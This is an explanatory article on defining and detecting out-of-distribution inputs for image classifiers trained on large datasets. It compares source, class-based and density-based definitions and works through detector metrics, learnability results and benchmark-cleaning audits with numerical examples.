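# Whether in-distribution and out-of-distribution data can be told apart when the training set is web-scale

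## What "in-distribution" and "out-of-distribution" are supposed to mean

In machine learning, an input is in-distribution (ID) for a model if it counts as coming from the probability distribution behind the model's training examples, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. The distinction matters because a model that does well on familiar inputs can fail on unfamiliar ones, often with no outward sign. Engineers therefore build OOD detectors, programs that flag unfamiliar inputs so that the system can decline to answer or refer them to a person. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier, which should reject a user's selfie instead of labeling it as a dish.

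Researchers settled on these terms while working with small, tidy datasets. Many models now learn from billions of items collected from the web, including some that are rare, ambiguous or badly learned. It is unclear what lies outside such a collection, or whether everything inside it should be called in-distribution. The answer depends largely on what "counts as coming from" the training distribution means, and researchers have used several different definitions.

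### The training distribution

The standard theory starts from a hypothetical process that produces examples, each an input x with its correct label y. The training distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each pair. The training set consists of independent draws from P, which nobody observes directly.

This assumption lets us estimate how accurate a model will be on new data. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. The network misclassified 4.81% of the 10,000 photographs kept out of training. If those photographs are fresh draws from P, sampling theory implies that the error rate on further draws from P is very probably between 4.4% and 5.2%.

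The guarantee no longer holds if the inputs come from another distribution, Q, which often produces pictures that P almost never does. The test result then puts no limit on the error rate, which might be 5% or 95%. A model may still do well on Q, and many do, but the test set can't provide evidence of that.

"In-distribution" cannot simply mean "in the training set". If it did, every new photograph would be OOD, including all 10,000 test images, and a detector would only need to check inputs against a list of the training files. The accuracy guarantee would also be pointless, since it concerns inputs outside the training set. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) cite a result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that in high-dimensional spaces such as images, new points almost never fall between the training points, so even ordinary test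 images lie outside the region that the training images enclose. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training data themselves are ID beyond dispute. Researchers get round this by treating the test split of the same dataset as ID. That is a sensible choice, but the theory does not determine how much data beyond the test split should also count as ID.

### How a detector reaches a verdict

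A typical detector is added to an already trained model. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the oldest standard method, maximum softmax probability, which illustrates all the components of such a detector.

1. The trained classifier takes an image and computes one raw number z for each class.
2. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1: the probability of class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j.
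3. The detector takes the largest of these probabilities and subtracts it from 1. The result is the OOD score, which is high when the classifier favours no class strongly.
4. The detector compares the score with a threshold. At or above the threshold the verdict is OOD, below it ID.

Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck. For one image, the raw numbers are 4, 1 and 0, which softmax turns into 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 after rounding, so the OOD score is 0.06. For another image, the raw numbers are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, so the largest probability is only 0.40 and the score is 0.60. With a threshold of 0.35, the detector accepts the first image and flags the second.

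The method works better than the quality of its probabilities would suggest. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, which is far too high to take at face value. But its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, and a detector relies only on that difference in rank.

Two measures of success recur throughout the literature. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

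A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept many OOD images at the FPR95 threshold. Suppose there are 20 ID images, of which 18 have OOD scores of 0.05 or less, one scores 0.30 and one scores 0.60. Suppose also that five OOD images score 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.70. Of the 100 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD image, the OOD image has the higher score in 94: all 90 pairs that include a low-scoring ID image, three that include the ID image at 0.30, and one that includes the ID image at 0.60. The AUROC is therefore 0.94. To accept 95% of the ID images, or 19 of the 20, the threshold has to be just above 0.30. Two of the five OOD images score below that, so FPR95 is 40%. A similar gap appears in practice. With CIFAR-10 as ID and cropped pictures from another collection as OOD, Liang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.953 for maximum softmax probability but an FPR95 of 34.7%,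 which means that about a third of the OOD images were accepted.

None of the four steps refers to a distribution. The detector computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Researchers label the test images ID or OOD beforehand, and they use those labels both to set the threshold and to count the detector's mistakes. Changing the labelling rule therefore changes the detector's measured performance without changing the detector.

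### Two kinds of shift

Inputs can depart from the training distribution in two main ways, and researchers give them separate names.

Semantic shift is a change in which classes appear. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs cannot label a frog correctly, because neither of its classes fits. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look while their classes stay the same. In the university textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) illustrates it with a classifier that is trained on photographs of dogs and then receives drawings of dogs. The correct label is still "dog", but he expects the classifier to fail because the pixels are so different from those of the training photographs.

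Semantic shift seems to be a yes-or-no matter, since a frog either belongs to one of the classes or doesn't, but covariate shift comes in degrees. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. No single step in those figures marks where the images left the distribution.

Researchers also disagree about what a detector should do with covariate shift. Most work on image classifiers treats it as something the model should handle. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used suite of tests, counts a blurry dog as ID because it is still a dog. Yang and colleagues accept in their survey that some uses call for the opposite policy. In medical imaging, for instance, one may want the model to refuse any input that deviates from its training data, even if it belongs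 to a familiar class.

### One dataset in, another dataset out

To test a detector, researchers need images labeled as ID or OOD, but they can't check images against P directly. Hendrycks and Gimpel instead counted the test split of the training dataset as ID and took OOD images from other existing datasets. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" and says reusing datasets was appealing because earlier work on anomalies had often relied on poor or proprietary data. With CIFAR-10 as ID and the scene database SUN as OOD, maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.95.

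The substitute became the convention. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), the first version of the same test suite, describes the common practice as treating one entire dataset as ID and several others that share no classes with it as OOD. A typical pair is CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. To keep the classes separate, the OpenOOD team removed 1,207 images showing CIFAR-10 classes from Tiny ImageNet before using it as OOD for CIFAR-10.

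For pairs like CIFAR-10 and SVHN, it mostly didn't matter which definition of OOD was used, because every plausible one gave the same result. An SVHN picture of a house number comes from a different dataset, shows none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, looks unlike any of the training photographs, and leaves the classifier with no correct answer to give. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) makes a similar point about detectors: in such distant pairs the style changes along with the class, so a detector that responds to style alone will score well.

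An early result hinted that the criteria could conflict. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, using tweets as one OOD set and weblogs as another. The weblogs were labelled OOD by convention, but the AUROC on them was only 0.61, and Hendrycks and Gimpel noted that these examples were "atypically close to the training distribution".

### A thousand classes, then the web

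ImageNet-1K, the next standard ID dataset, has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, from household objects to more than a hundred breeds of dog. In *MOS*, Huang and Li (2021) compared it with images from four other collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (surface patterns). Three of these overlap with ImageNet in subject, so they went through lists of concepts and picked the OOD categories by hand, including 110 kinds of plant, as well as scenes such as forests and icebergs. CIFAR-10 had required almost no work of this kind.

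Detection also became much harder. Huang and Li trained the same kind of network on random subsets of ImageNet classes and scored images by maximum softmax probability. FPR95 rose from 17% with 50 classes to 77% with all 1,000, meaning that the detector accepted about three-quarters of the OOD images. They attributed this to the growing number of ways in which an image can be OOD as the classes multiply. Part of the cause is probably simpler, since a classifier that splits its probability between two similar terriers gives an ordinary dog photograph the same high OOD score as a strange object. Their own detector, which first sorts the classes into broad groups, reduced the average FPR95 on the four collections to 40%.

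The number of classes also made distance harder to define. Researchers often separate near-OOD sets, which resemble the ID data, from far-OOD sets, which do not. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues could divide the sets by subject matter. For ImageNet-1K, they judged that 1,000 diverse categories made such a division "hard or ambiguous", so they sorted the OOD sets by how well existing detectors performed on them. "Near" in the ImageNet-1K grouping therefore reflects detector performance at least as much as the content of the images.

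Datasets built from web crawls have no list of classes. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset of 5.85 billion images with captions. The team started with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept images that came with alt-text, the words a page supplies for when a picture cannot load. They then used CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents pictures and texts as vectors in one shared space, to discard pairs whose vectors were too far apart. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. Nobody checked the remainder by hand, and the captions include product names and keywords meant for search engines. The team warned that the dataset was not a finished product.

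One can still hold back a random million pairs from LAION-5B and treat them as ID, but it is hard to find OOD data to compare them with. The plants, forests and icebergs that serve as OOD for ImageNet are ordinary photographs of the sort people post online, and a crawl of this size very probably contains many like them. One response has been to change what OOD refers to. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024), OOD detection with CLIP depends on a list of class names the user types in, not on CLIP's training data. An image is OOD if it belongs to none of those classes. A photograph of a zebra is then OOD for someone who typed "cat" and "dog", even if CLIP's training data included many zebras.

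### Four ways to draw the line

Once the criteria stop agreeing, one has to say which of them defines the term. There are four main candidates.

- By source and class: an input is ID if the process that produced the training set also produced it, in practice if it comes from the same dataset (the source definition), or if it shows one of the classes the model was trained to name (the class-based definition).
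- By density: an input is ID if the training data are dense enough around it, whether or not it was itself in the training set.
- By model: an input is OOD for a given model if that model has not learned to handle it, which Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, make concrete as an input the deployed model cannot predict correctly.
- By named reference only: web-scale training leaves no single line to find, so "OOD" has a meaning only relative to a stated set of data, such as one stage of training in the scheme of Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*.

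## The view that source and class labels draw the line

Most people who build and test OOD detectors assume that the line between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data exists and is easy to state. They draw it by an input's source or, in most current image benchmarks, by its class. On this view, detectors' mistakes and wrongly labelled test images are defects to repair and don't make the line itself unclear.

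### Where an input came from

Under the source definition, an input is in-distribution if it was literally drawn from the training distribution. Liang and colleagues express this with a hidden variable Z for each test image, which is 0 if the image came from the training distribution P and 1 if it came from some other distribution Q. The detector has to guess Z from the image alone. This set-up doesn't refer to how common or typical the image is.

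A rare training image is therefore ID by definition. If one in a million photographs drawn from the training distribution shows a hedgehog in a teacup, that photograph is as much ID as any picture of a tabby cat. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) likewise distinguishes OOD detection from the search for outliers. An outlier may come from a low-density region of the training distribution, so finding one doesn't show that the distribution has changed.

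A good statistical reason to count rare inputs as ID is that the accuracy guarantee covers everything P produces, in the proportions P produces it. Suppose that 5% of a process's images are oddities, and that a classifier gets 40% of these and 2% of the rest wrong. Its overall error rate is 3.9%, and a random test set will estimate that rate correctly because it contains its share of oddities. Relabeling the oddities as OOD lowers the reported rate to 2%, but that figure no longer describes the inputs the process produces. A user whose inputs are mostly oddities will see a higher error rate than 3.9%, but the source definition handles this case correctly too, because that user's inputs come from a different distribution.

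### What an input shows

The class-based definition uses an input's content instead of its source. In their survey, Yang and colleagues recommend that for most tasks "distribution" should mean the label distribution, so that OOD data share no labels with the training data. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, write the quantity a detector should estimate as P(y ∉ Y_in | x), the probability that the correct label y of input x lies outside the set Y_in of training labels. Their reason is safety, since any answer the classifier gives is wrong when the correct label is outside that set.

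The two definitions conflict when a classifier trained on photographs is given a cartoon of a dog. The cartoon is OOD by source because it came from a different process, but ID by class because it shows a dog. Earlier tests either left such images out or counted them as OOD, but *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* argues that they should count as ID because machine learning aims to generalize beyond the training data. One of its benchmarks uses chest X-rays from a single Spanish image bank to train a COVID-19 classifier. It counts chest X-rays from two other sources as ID, because a diagnostic system should work in more than one hospital, and X-rays of bones as OOD.

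This argument depends on what the system is for. Yang and colleagues make exceptions for medical imaging and for game-playing programs that by design cannot transfer to another environment. Such a program should refuse to act when the environment changes. The same cartoon or altered game screen can therefore be in-distribution for one application and out-of-distribution for another.

An example can also be OOD by class but arguably ID by source. A common test trains a classifier on six of the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST collection and holds out the other four. A held-out 7 is clearly OOD by class. The source definition gives a firm answer only after someone has specified which steps belong to "the process". The 7 is ID if the process is just the collection of handwriting, but OOD if it also includes the removal of four digits. Similarly, a pair that LAION-5B's filter discarded came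 from the same crawl as the pairs it kept, but it is ID only if the filter doesn't count as part of the process.

### When both sources could have produced the input

Even with the source fully described, a detector has to judge single inputs, and two processes can produce the same one. The best it can do then is estimate a probability. Let p(x) be the density of ID inputs at x, roughly how often the training process produces inputs near x. Let q(x) be the same for OOD inputs, and let π be the share of OOD inputs among everything the system receives. Bayes' rule gives

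P(OOD | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x)).

In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) use an equivalent formula for the probability that an input is ID. They note that it is the optimal basis for a decision if the OOD inputs follow the assumed q.

Take inputs that are single numbers. ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and one input in a hundred is OOD. In symbols, p = N(0,1), q = N(2,1) and π = 0.01. Now the number 2 arrives. It is the most typical OOD value there is and lies well out in the tail of the ID curve: q(2) is 0.399 and p(2) is 0.054. Yet

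P(OOD | x = 2) = 0.01 × 0.399 / (0.01 × 0.399 + 0.99 × 0.054) ≈ 0.07.

The input has about a 93% probability of being ID. Of 100,000 inputs, about 575 fall between 1.95 and 2.05, and about 535 of these are ID because ID inputs are much more common overall. The probability that the input is OOD would rise from about 7% to 45% if 10% of all inputs were OOD, and to 88% if half were.

With π at 1%, the probability that an input is OOD doesn't reach one half until x is about 3.3. A detector that flags everything above 3.3 makes the fewest possible errors, but it misses 90% of the OOD inputs. Its error rate is 0.95%, compared with 1% for a program that never flags anything. A lower threshold would catch more OOD inputs but make more errors overall, so whether to use one depends on how much worse a missed OOD input is than a false alarm.

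A defender of the source definition can rightly reply that this is uncertainty about a fact that isn't itself vague, since each input of 2 came from one process or the other. But then two identical inputs can have opposite correct labels, and no detector that works from the input alone can get both right. The training data also give us only p, so π and q have to come from somewhere else, and the choice of q matters a great deal. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that if q is uniform noise over all possible images, the formula ranks inputs in the same order as p alone. They doubt that a detector built to tell photographs from noise will be good at detecting photographs of unfamiliar things.

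### Why more training data does not help

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked whether enough training data could make up for the missing information. In their set-up, an algorithm receives only ID examples and outputs a detector. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, the detector's expected error approaches the lowest that any permitted detector could achieve. The stricter form of the definition requires this to hold for any share of OOD inputs.

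They proved that detection is not learnable in this sense if the ID and OOD distributions overlap, meaning that both give positive density to some region of inputs. The proof assumes that the permitted detectors include one that is perfect on ID inputs and one that is perfect on OOD inputs. This assumption is weak if the only verdicts are "ID" and "OOD", because a detector that accepts everything and one that rejects everything satisfy it.

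For the two bell curves, the best cut-off is 3.3 when 1% of inputs are OOD and 1 when half are. The ID training examples look the same in both situations, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing different cut-offs. A million more ID examples would improve the estimate of p but not of π. If the algorithm uses 3.3 and half the inputs turn out to be OOD, the error rate is 45% instead of 16%. If it uses 1 and only 1% are OOD, the error rate is 16% instead of 0.95%.

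When ID and OOD inputs overlap, no fixed detector achieves the lowest possible error rate at every value of π, the fraction of inputs that are OOD. A fixed detector's error rate is (1 − π) times its error on ID inputs plus π times its error on OOD inputs, so its graph against π is a straight line. The lowest achievable error is zero at π = 0, where a detector can accept everything, and at π = 1, where it can reject everything, but overlap makes it greater than zero in between. A straight line that is zero at both ends is zero throughout, so it cannot match this curve.

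*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that overlap can make OOD detection unlearnable under AUROC too. AUROC doesn't depend on π, but q is still unknown. In the example, ranking larger numbers as more likely to be OOD gives an AUROC of 0.92. If the OOD inputs centre on −2 instead, the same ranking scores 0.08. Ranking by distance from zero is a sensible hedge that scores about 0.86 in both cases, which is respectable but below the best possible score.

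These theorems rule out a general guarantee of near-optimal detection, but detectors can still be useful, since 0.86 without any knowledge of q is far better than guessing. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that a guarantee is possible when there is a minimum gap between the regions that ID and OOD inputs occupy, though the amount of data needed may have no fixed limit. A lack of overlap is not enough, because infinitely many pairs of distributions fit any finite sample. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties like this gap. Fang and colleagues likewise expect success when ID and OOD images clearly differ in both class and style, and advise against hoping for one algorithm that works everywhere.

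The class-based definition avoids part of this problem. If every image has one correct label that a viewer can tell from the image, no image can be both ID and OOD, even when a photograph from outside the dataset looks just like one inside it. An image can be both only when a viewer can't tell its label from the image alone. People who clean up test sets have had to consider how often this happens.

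### Cleaning the test sets

In 2022, Yang and colleagues on the OpenOOD team included 10,000 images from Species, a collection of wildlife photographs, in their OOD data for ImageNet-1K. They described all their OOD sets for ImageNet from such collections as carefully curated to exclude ID classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each test set commonly used for ImageNet-1K. They counted an image as OOD only if it showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. By that standard, 57.0% of the Species images they could judge were ID, as were 59.5% of the Places images, which came from categories that Huang and Li had picked by hand because they seemed to be absent from ImageNet. Only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant images were ID.

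Some of these errors were in the choice of categories. Places contributed "hayfield", although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and Species contributed a large group of fungi, although ImageNet has "mushroom". Other errors were in individual photographs, such as a picture of the sky with a plane in it, a table knife beside a plate, and a striped texture that was in fact a zebra. ImageNet's own photographs also commonly show several objects, so a single class name often describes only part of an image.

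Besides adding noise, the contamination penalized good models. In one test image, a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, hangs near some oranges, which are. A strong classifier identified the oranges with high confidence, which the test counted as wrongly accepting an OOD image. A weaker classifier predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which the test counted as a correct rejection. On Species, more than 85% of the apparent false acceptances by one strong detector contained ImageNet objects. Cleaning also improved some detectors' scores more than others'. On the cleaned Species sample, FPR95 improved by 25.6% for maximum softmax probability and by 33.2% for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far an image's embedding lies from the centre of the nearest class, relative to the spread of the training embeddings.

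Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a replacement called NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", and inspected all 5,879 images in its 64 classes themselves. The results give the class-based view some of its best support. One strong detector accepted 98% of the photographs of Galápagos fur seals as ID, usually because the classifier took them for sea lions. But a network trained on a larger set of classes, including "fur seal", labelled 92% of the same photographs correctly, so the detector missed a difference that is present in the images.

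Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about detectors in general. They trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used photographs of dogs as OOD data. The Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Dogs are easy to tell from cats, but the network's training had not required it to learn the difference. A poor detection score can therefore reflect what the training task required of the network rather than how hard ID and OOD images are to separate.

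### Detectors that respond to style

NINCO's photographs come from many sources, so they may differ from ImageNet in style as well as in class. To test the effect of class alone, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, took 31,807 OOD images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K's classes come. The images in both were collected the same way, so differences in style should be small.

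Yang and colleagues chose those classes by starting with WordNet, the dictionary-like hierarchy of concepts that supplies ImageNet's class names, and removing candidates in several rounds. They dropped every ImageNet-1K class along with all broader and narrower terms, since a photograph of a "frozen dessert" may well show ice cream. They dropped every kind of organism because WordNet's entries for living things are inconsistent. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the hierarchy doesn't connect the two. They then removed classes that overlap in ways no hierarchy would show. Photographs of a "basin" and a "lakeside" are often indistinguishable, people confuse violins with violas unless they see them side by side, and nearly every picture of an aqualung shows a scuba diver wearing one. Selecting the final classes by hand took 20 hours, and a last check for mislabelled images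 took another six.

Newer detectors lost most of their apparent advantage over maximum softmax probability on ImageNet-OOD, where style is held nearly constant. Yang and colleagues averaged AUROC over 13 networks trained on ImageNet-1K. On OpenImage-O, an earlier OOD set, the best newer detector reached 0.901, compared with 0.846 for maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet-OOD, the corresponding scores were 0.807 and 0.798.

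Yang and colleagues also compared covariate shift with semantic shift. They treated sketches of ImageNet classes as ID, as the class-based definition requires, and photographs of unfamiliar classes from ImageNet-OOD as OOD. All nine detectors scored below 0.5. The lowest score, 0.263, came from a method that measures distance to the nearest training embeddings. It gave the sketch a higher OOD score than the photograph about three times out of four. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich had a similar effect. The classifier still labeled it an ostrich with 98% confidence, but one detector, ViM, ranked it as more ID than only 61.6% of the ImageNet-OOD images, down from 99% before the zoom.

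Some of this sensitivity doesn't come from learning. Yang and colleagues ran detectors on networks with random weights, which have no training distribution, so every image should be equally unusual. The detectors still tended to classify blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID.

The sketch result is a serious failure under the class-based definition, because the detectors flag the wrong images. It is much less serious under the source definition, because ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-1K come from nearly the same process and sketches come from a different one. A detector that gives sketches higher out-of-distribution scores is then doing roughly what it should. An engineer who doesn't know which definition was used to evaluate the detectors could replace a good one with a bad one.

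### What cleaning leaves undecided

The clean-up projects show that careful people can apply the class line to most photographs. But both teams handled most hard cases by removing them. Bitterwolf and colleagues left unclear images out of their audit (up to 6.7% of the sample, for Places) and also kept them out of NINCO. Yang and colleagues removed violas. The cleaned sets therefore measure how well detectors do where the line is clear, and can't be used to decide whether a viola should count as in-distribution.

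Some of the decisions also go beyond correcting errors. ImageNet's orangutan class lists *Pongo pygmaeus* among its names, which refers only to the Bornean species, but Bitterwolf and colleagues ruled that a Sumatran orangutan can't count as OOD because it fits the plain word "orangutan". They accepted the northern elephant seal as distinct from a sea lion, partly because it has no external ears. These rulings are reasonable, but someone who read the class names more strictly could decide differently about the orangutan. The two teams also made different choices about whole categories. More than half of NINCO's classes come from Species, so it includes many living things, while ImageNet-OOD excludes them all.

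A harder case is a classifier trained only on the labels "dog" and "vehicle" that then receives a cat. If the first category means dogs, the cat belongs to a new class. But the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat belongs to a familiar class and only looks unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues used WordNet to find the broadest categories that ImageNet-1K's classes could stand for, and chose OOD classes outside them. This is a cautious way to build a test set, but it doesn't establish which categories any particular network learned.

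Software can't take over the judging either, at least for difficult test sets. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that an automatic filter for challenging OOD images would already have to solve the detection problem that the test is meant to pose. Training without labels doesn't remove the need for judgment either. Yang and colleagues prove that if a network's training objective depends only on features unrelated to the labels, the most compact representation that serves the objective retains no information about those labels. A detector built on that representation can't find examples with new labels. In one of their experiments, on spotting unfamiliar facial expressions, a network trained on faces without labels made little use of eyebrows and mouths.

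None of this makes the class line arbitrary. Class labels have always come from people, and 26 hours of their time was enough to produce a usable test for a thousand classes. But cleaning alone can't determine which images are ID or OOD, because someone first has to choose the classes and decide how broadly to read them. For example, a photograph of a stranger smiling is ID if faces are sorted by expression, but OOD if they are sorted by identity.

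## The view that data density draws the line

The source and class-based definitions both rely on information that an input doesn't carry with it: where it came from, or which of a chosen list of classes it belongs to. The density definition uses only the training data. An input x is in-distribution if

p(x) ≥ λ,

where p(x) is the density of the training distribution at x and λ is a threshold that someone has to choose. Put loosely, x is ID if enough of the training data resembles it. This suits web crawls, which have no list of classes and whose source, "the web", excludes very little.

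### Level sets

The idea predates the term "out-of-distribution". Engineers who monitor jet engines or computer networks usually have many records of normal behaviour and few or none of the faults they are looking for. In *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) started from the common assumption that "anomalies are not concentrated". They call an observation normal if the density at that point exceeds a threshold ρ, and anomalous otherwise. The normal observations then form a level set of the density, just as the land above 500 metres forms a region on a contour map.

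A density is defined only relative to a reference distribution μ. In the definition, h(x) is how many times more common observations near x are than they would be under μ. Changing μ can therefore change which points are anomalous, even if ρ stays the same. Many standard methods implicitly assume a uniform μ, which gives equal volumes of the input space equal weight.

Steinwart and colleagues also explained why a popular method for finding anomalies works. Researchers generate ρ artificial observations from μ for every real one, then train a classifier to tell real from artificial. An observation at x is real with probability h(x) / (h(x) + ρ), which is above one half exactly where h(x) > ρ, so an ideal classifier recovers the level set. Researchers can also use this method to compare detectors, because they can estimate the classifier's error rate on a test set, whereas they can't check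 an estimated level set against the true one, which is unknown.

The calculation is Bayes' rule again, with μ in place of q. The density definition makes μ part of what "OOD" means, whereas under the source definition μ would only be a guess at the distribution of OOD inputs. The correct verdict therefore depends on p, μ and the threshold, not on the unknown q or on π, the share of inputs that are OOD. This avoids the impossibility results of Fang and colleagues, because p is the only unknown and more training data improves our estimate of it. Steinwart and colleagues prove that a modified support vector machine classifier approaches the correct level set as the training set grows.

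### A small cluster far from the rest

Suppose the training inputs are single numbers with density

p(x) = 0.999·N(0,1) + 0.001·N(8,1),

and we draw 100,000 of them. About 99,900 fall in a large cluster around 0 and about 100 in a small cluster around 8.

People who build detectors usually set the threshold to keep 95% of the ID data. Here that gives λ ≈ 0.0575, and the accepted region runs from about −1.97 to 1.97. The density at 8, the centre of the small cluster, is only about 0.0004, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Every point in that cluster is therefore OOD, although all of them are training data. The threshold rejects about 5,000 training points in total, and about 4,900 of them come from the edges of the large cluster.

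Collecting more data in the same way would not raise the density near 8. A billion draws would put about a million points there, but the density would still be 0.0004, because density measures the share of the data in a region, not the number of examples. A million examples may well be enough for a model to learn from, so a region can be OOD by this definition and still contain many examples.

A lower threshold would help. One that kept 99.9% of the data would accept the centre of the small cluster, along with values as far as 3.7 from the centre of the large one. The 95% figure is a convention and has no basis in the data.

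Changing the mix of data also moves the line. Suppose a developer decides that the small cluster is important and repeats each of its points 200 times. The cluster now makes up about 17% of the collection. The density at 8 rises to 0.067 while the 95% threshold falls to 0.027, so the centre is now ID, as is everything between about 6.65 and 9.35. The accepted part of the large cluster also widens, to about ±2.25. An input of 2.1 was OOD before and is ID now, although the developer did nothing to the data near it. (Repeating the points about 41 times would have been enough to bring in the centre.)

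This result is defensible because the model trains on the reweighted collection, so that is the training distribution, and examples near 8 are now common in it. But the developer has added no new information. The reweighted density is the same whether the cluster holds 20,000 different examples or 200 copies of each of 100. Filtering and removing duplicates also move the line by changing the density, so for a filtered dataset like LAION-5B, the line partly reflects decisions by the people who built it. Under the source definition, the points near 8 were already ID before the reweighting.

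### Estimating density from nearest neighbours

Nobody can write down the density of photographs, so a detector has to estimate it from examples. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) use the distance between a new image's embedding and those of the training images.

1. The trained network turns every training image into an embedding, taken from the layer just before its final output. The detector rescales each embedding to length 1.
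2. It does the same for the new image and computes the distance to every training embedding.
3. It finds the k-th smallest of these distances, r, with k set to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet.
4. If r is above a threshold, the verdict is OOD. Setting the usual 95% threshold requires no OOD images.

The distance works as a density estimate because k of the n training points lie within r of the new one. Their share, k/n, divided by the volume of the region they occupy, approximates the density. For rescaled embeddings with m coordinates, the estimate is

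p̂ = k / (c·n·r^(m−1)),

where c is a constant. A larger distance always means a lower estimated density, so the detector can rank images by r and never needs to compute p̂.

In the two-cluster example, the region is an interval of length 2r. With 100,000 points and k = 50, the 50th nearest neighbour is about 0.0006 away from 0 and about 0.67 away from 8. The estimated density at 8 is therefore 0.0005 / 1.34, or about 0.00037, close to the true value of 0.0004.

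The method had an average FPR95 of 38.5% on the four OOD collections that Huang and Li assembled for ImageNet-1K, compared with 63.2% for a Mahalanobis detector using the same network. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the Mahalanobis method's assumption that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud in the embedding space, which their statistical tests rejected. When they searched only a random 1% of the training images and reduced k from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 rose only to 39.2%, as expected of a density estimate when the ratio k/n stays the same. Searching fewer images also makes the method more practical for very large datasets.

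Sun and colleagues designed the detector around density but tested it on OOD images chosen by class, and the two criteria can disagree. With a network trained in the ordinary way, FPR95 was 10.9% for Textures and 78.2% for Places. Close-up photographs of surfaces are unlike most of ImageNet, whereas scenes often contain ImageNet objects, as the audit by Bitterwolf and colleagues showed for Places. Part of the 78.2% therefore comes from images wrongly labeled OOD. Another part may be photographs that show no ImageNet class but closely resemble many training images, and the detector is right to accept those under the density definition.

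Sun and colleagues also prove that their rule makes the same decisions as Bayes' rule with the estimated densities, provided that OOD inputs are equally likely everywhere outside the dense region of ID data and never occur inside it. This is a strong assumption about where foreign images fall. But if "OOD" means "outside the dense region", OOD inputs never occur inside that region by definition.

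### Why not use the support or the convex hull?

Two other definitions also depend only on the training data, and they seem simpler because they need no threshold. The first counts x as ID if it lies in the support of the training distribution, meaning roughly that the distribution could produce it. Bayer, Münch and Arens (2020), in *Image-based OoD-Detector Principles on Graph-based Input Data in Human Action Recognition*, point out that this accepts far too much. The density of N(0,1) is positive everywhere, even at 50, where it is about 10⁻⁵⁴³, so no number would be OOD. They therefore require an ID input to be "significantly explainable" by the distribution, which in effect brings back a threshold.

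The second uses the convex hull of the training set, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every training point. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around pins placed at the points. A point is in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

With few dimensions, the hull tends to be too large. In the two-cluster example it runs from about −4.4 to 10.5, so it includes 5, which lies in the gap between the clusters. Under the hull definition, 5 is therefore in-distribution, just as 0 is, even though the density at 5 is about 0.000006 and we would expect only about 0.1 points within 0.1 of it in 100,000 draws.

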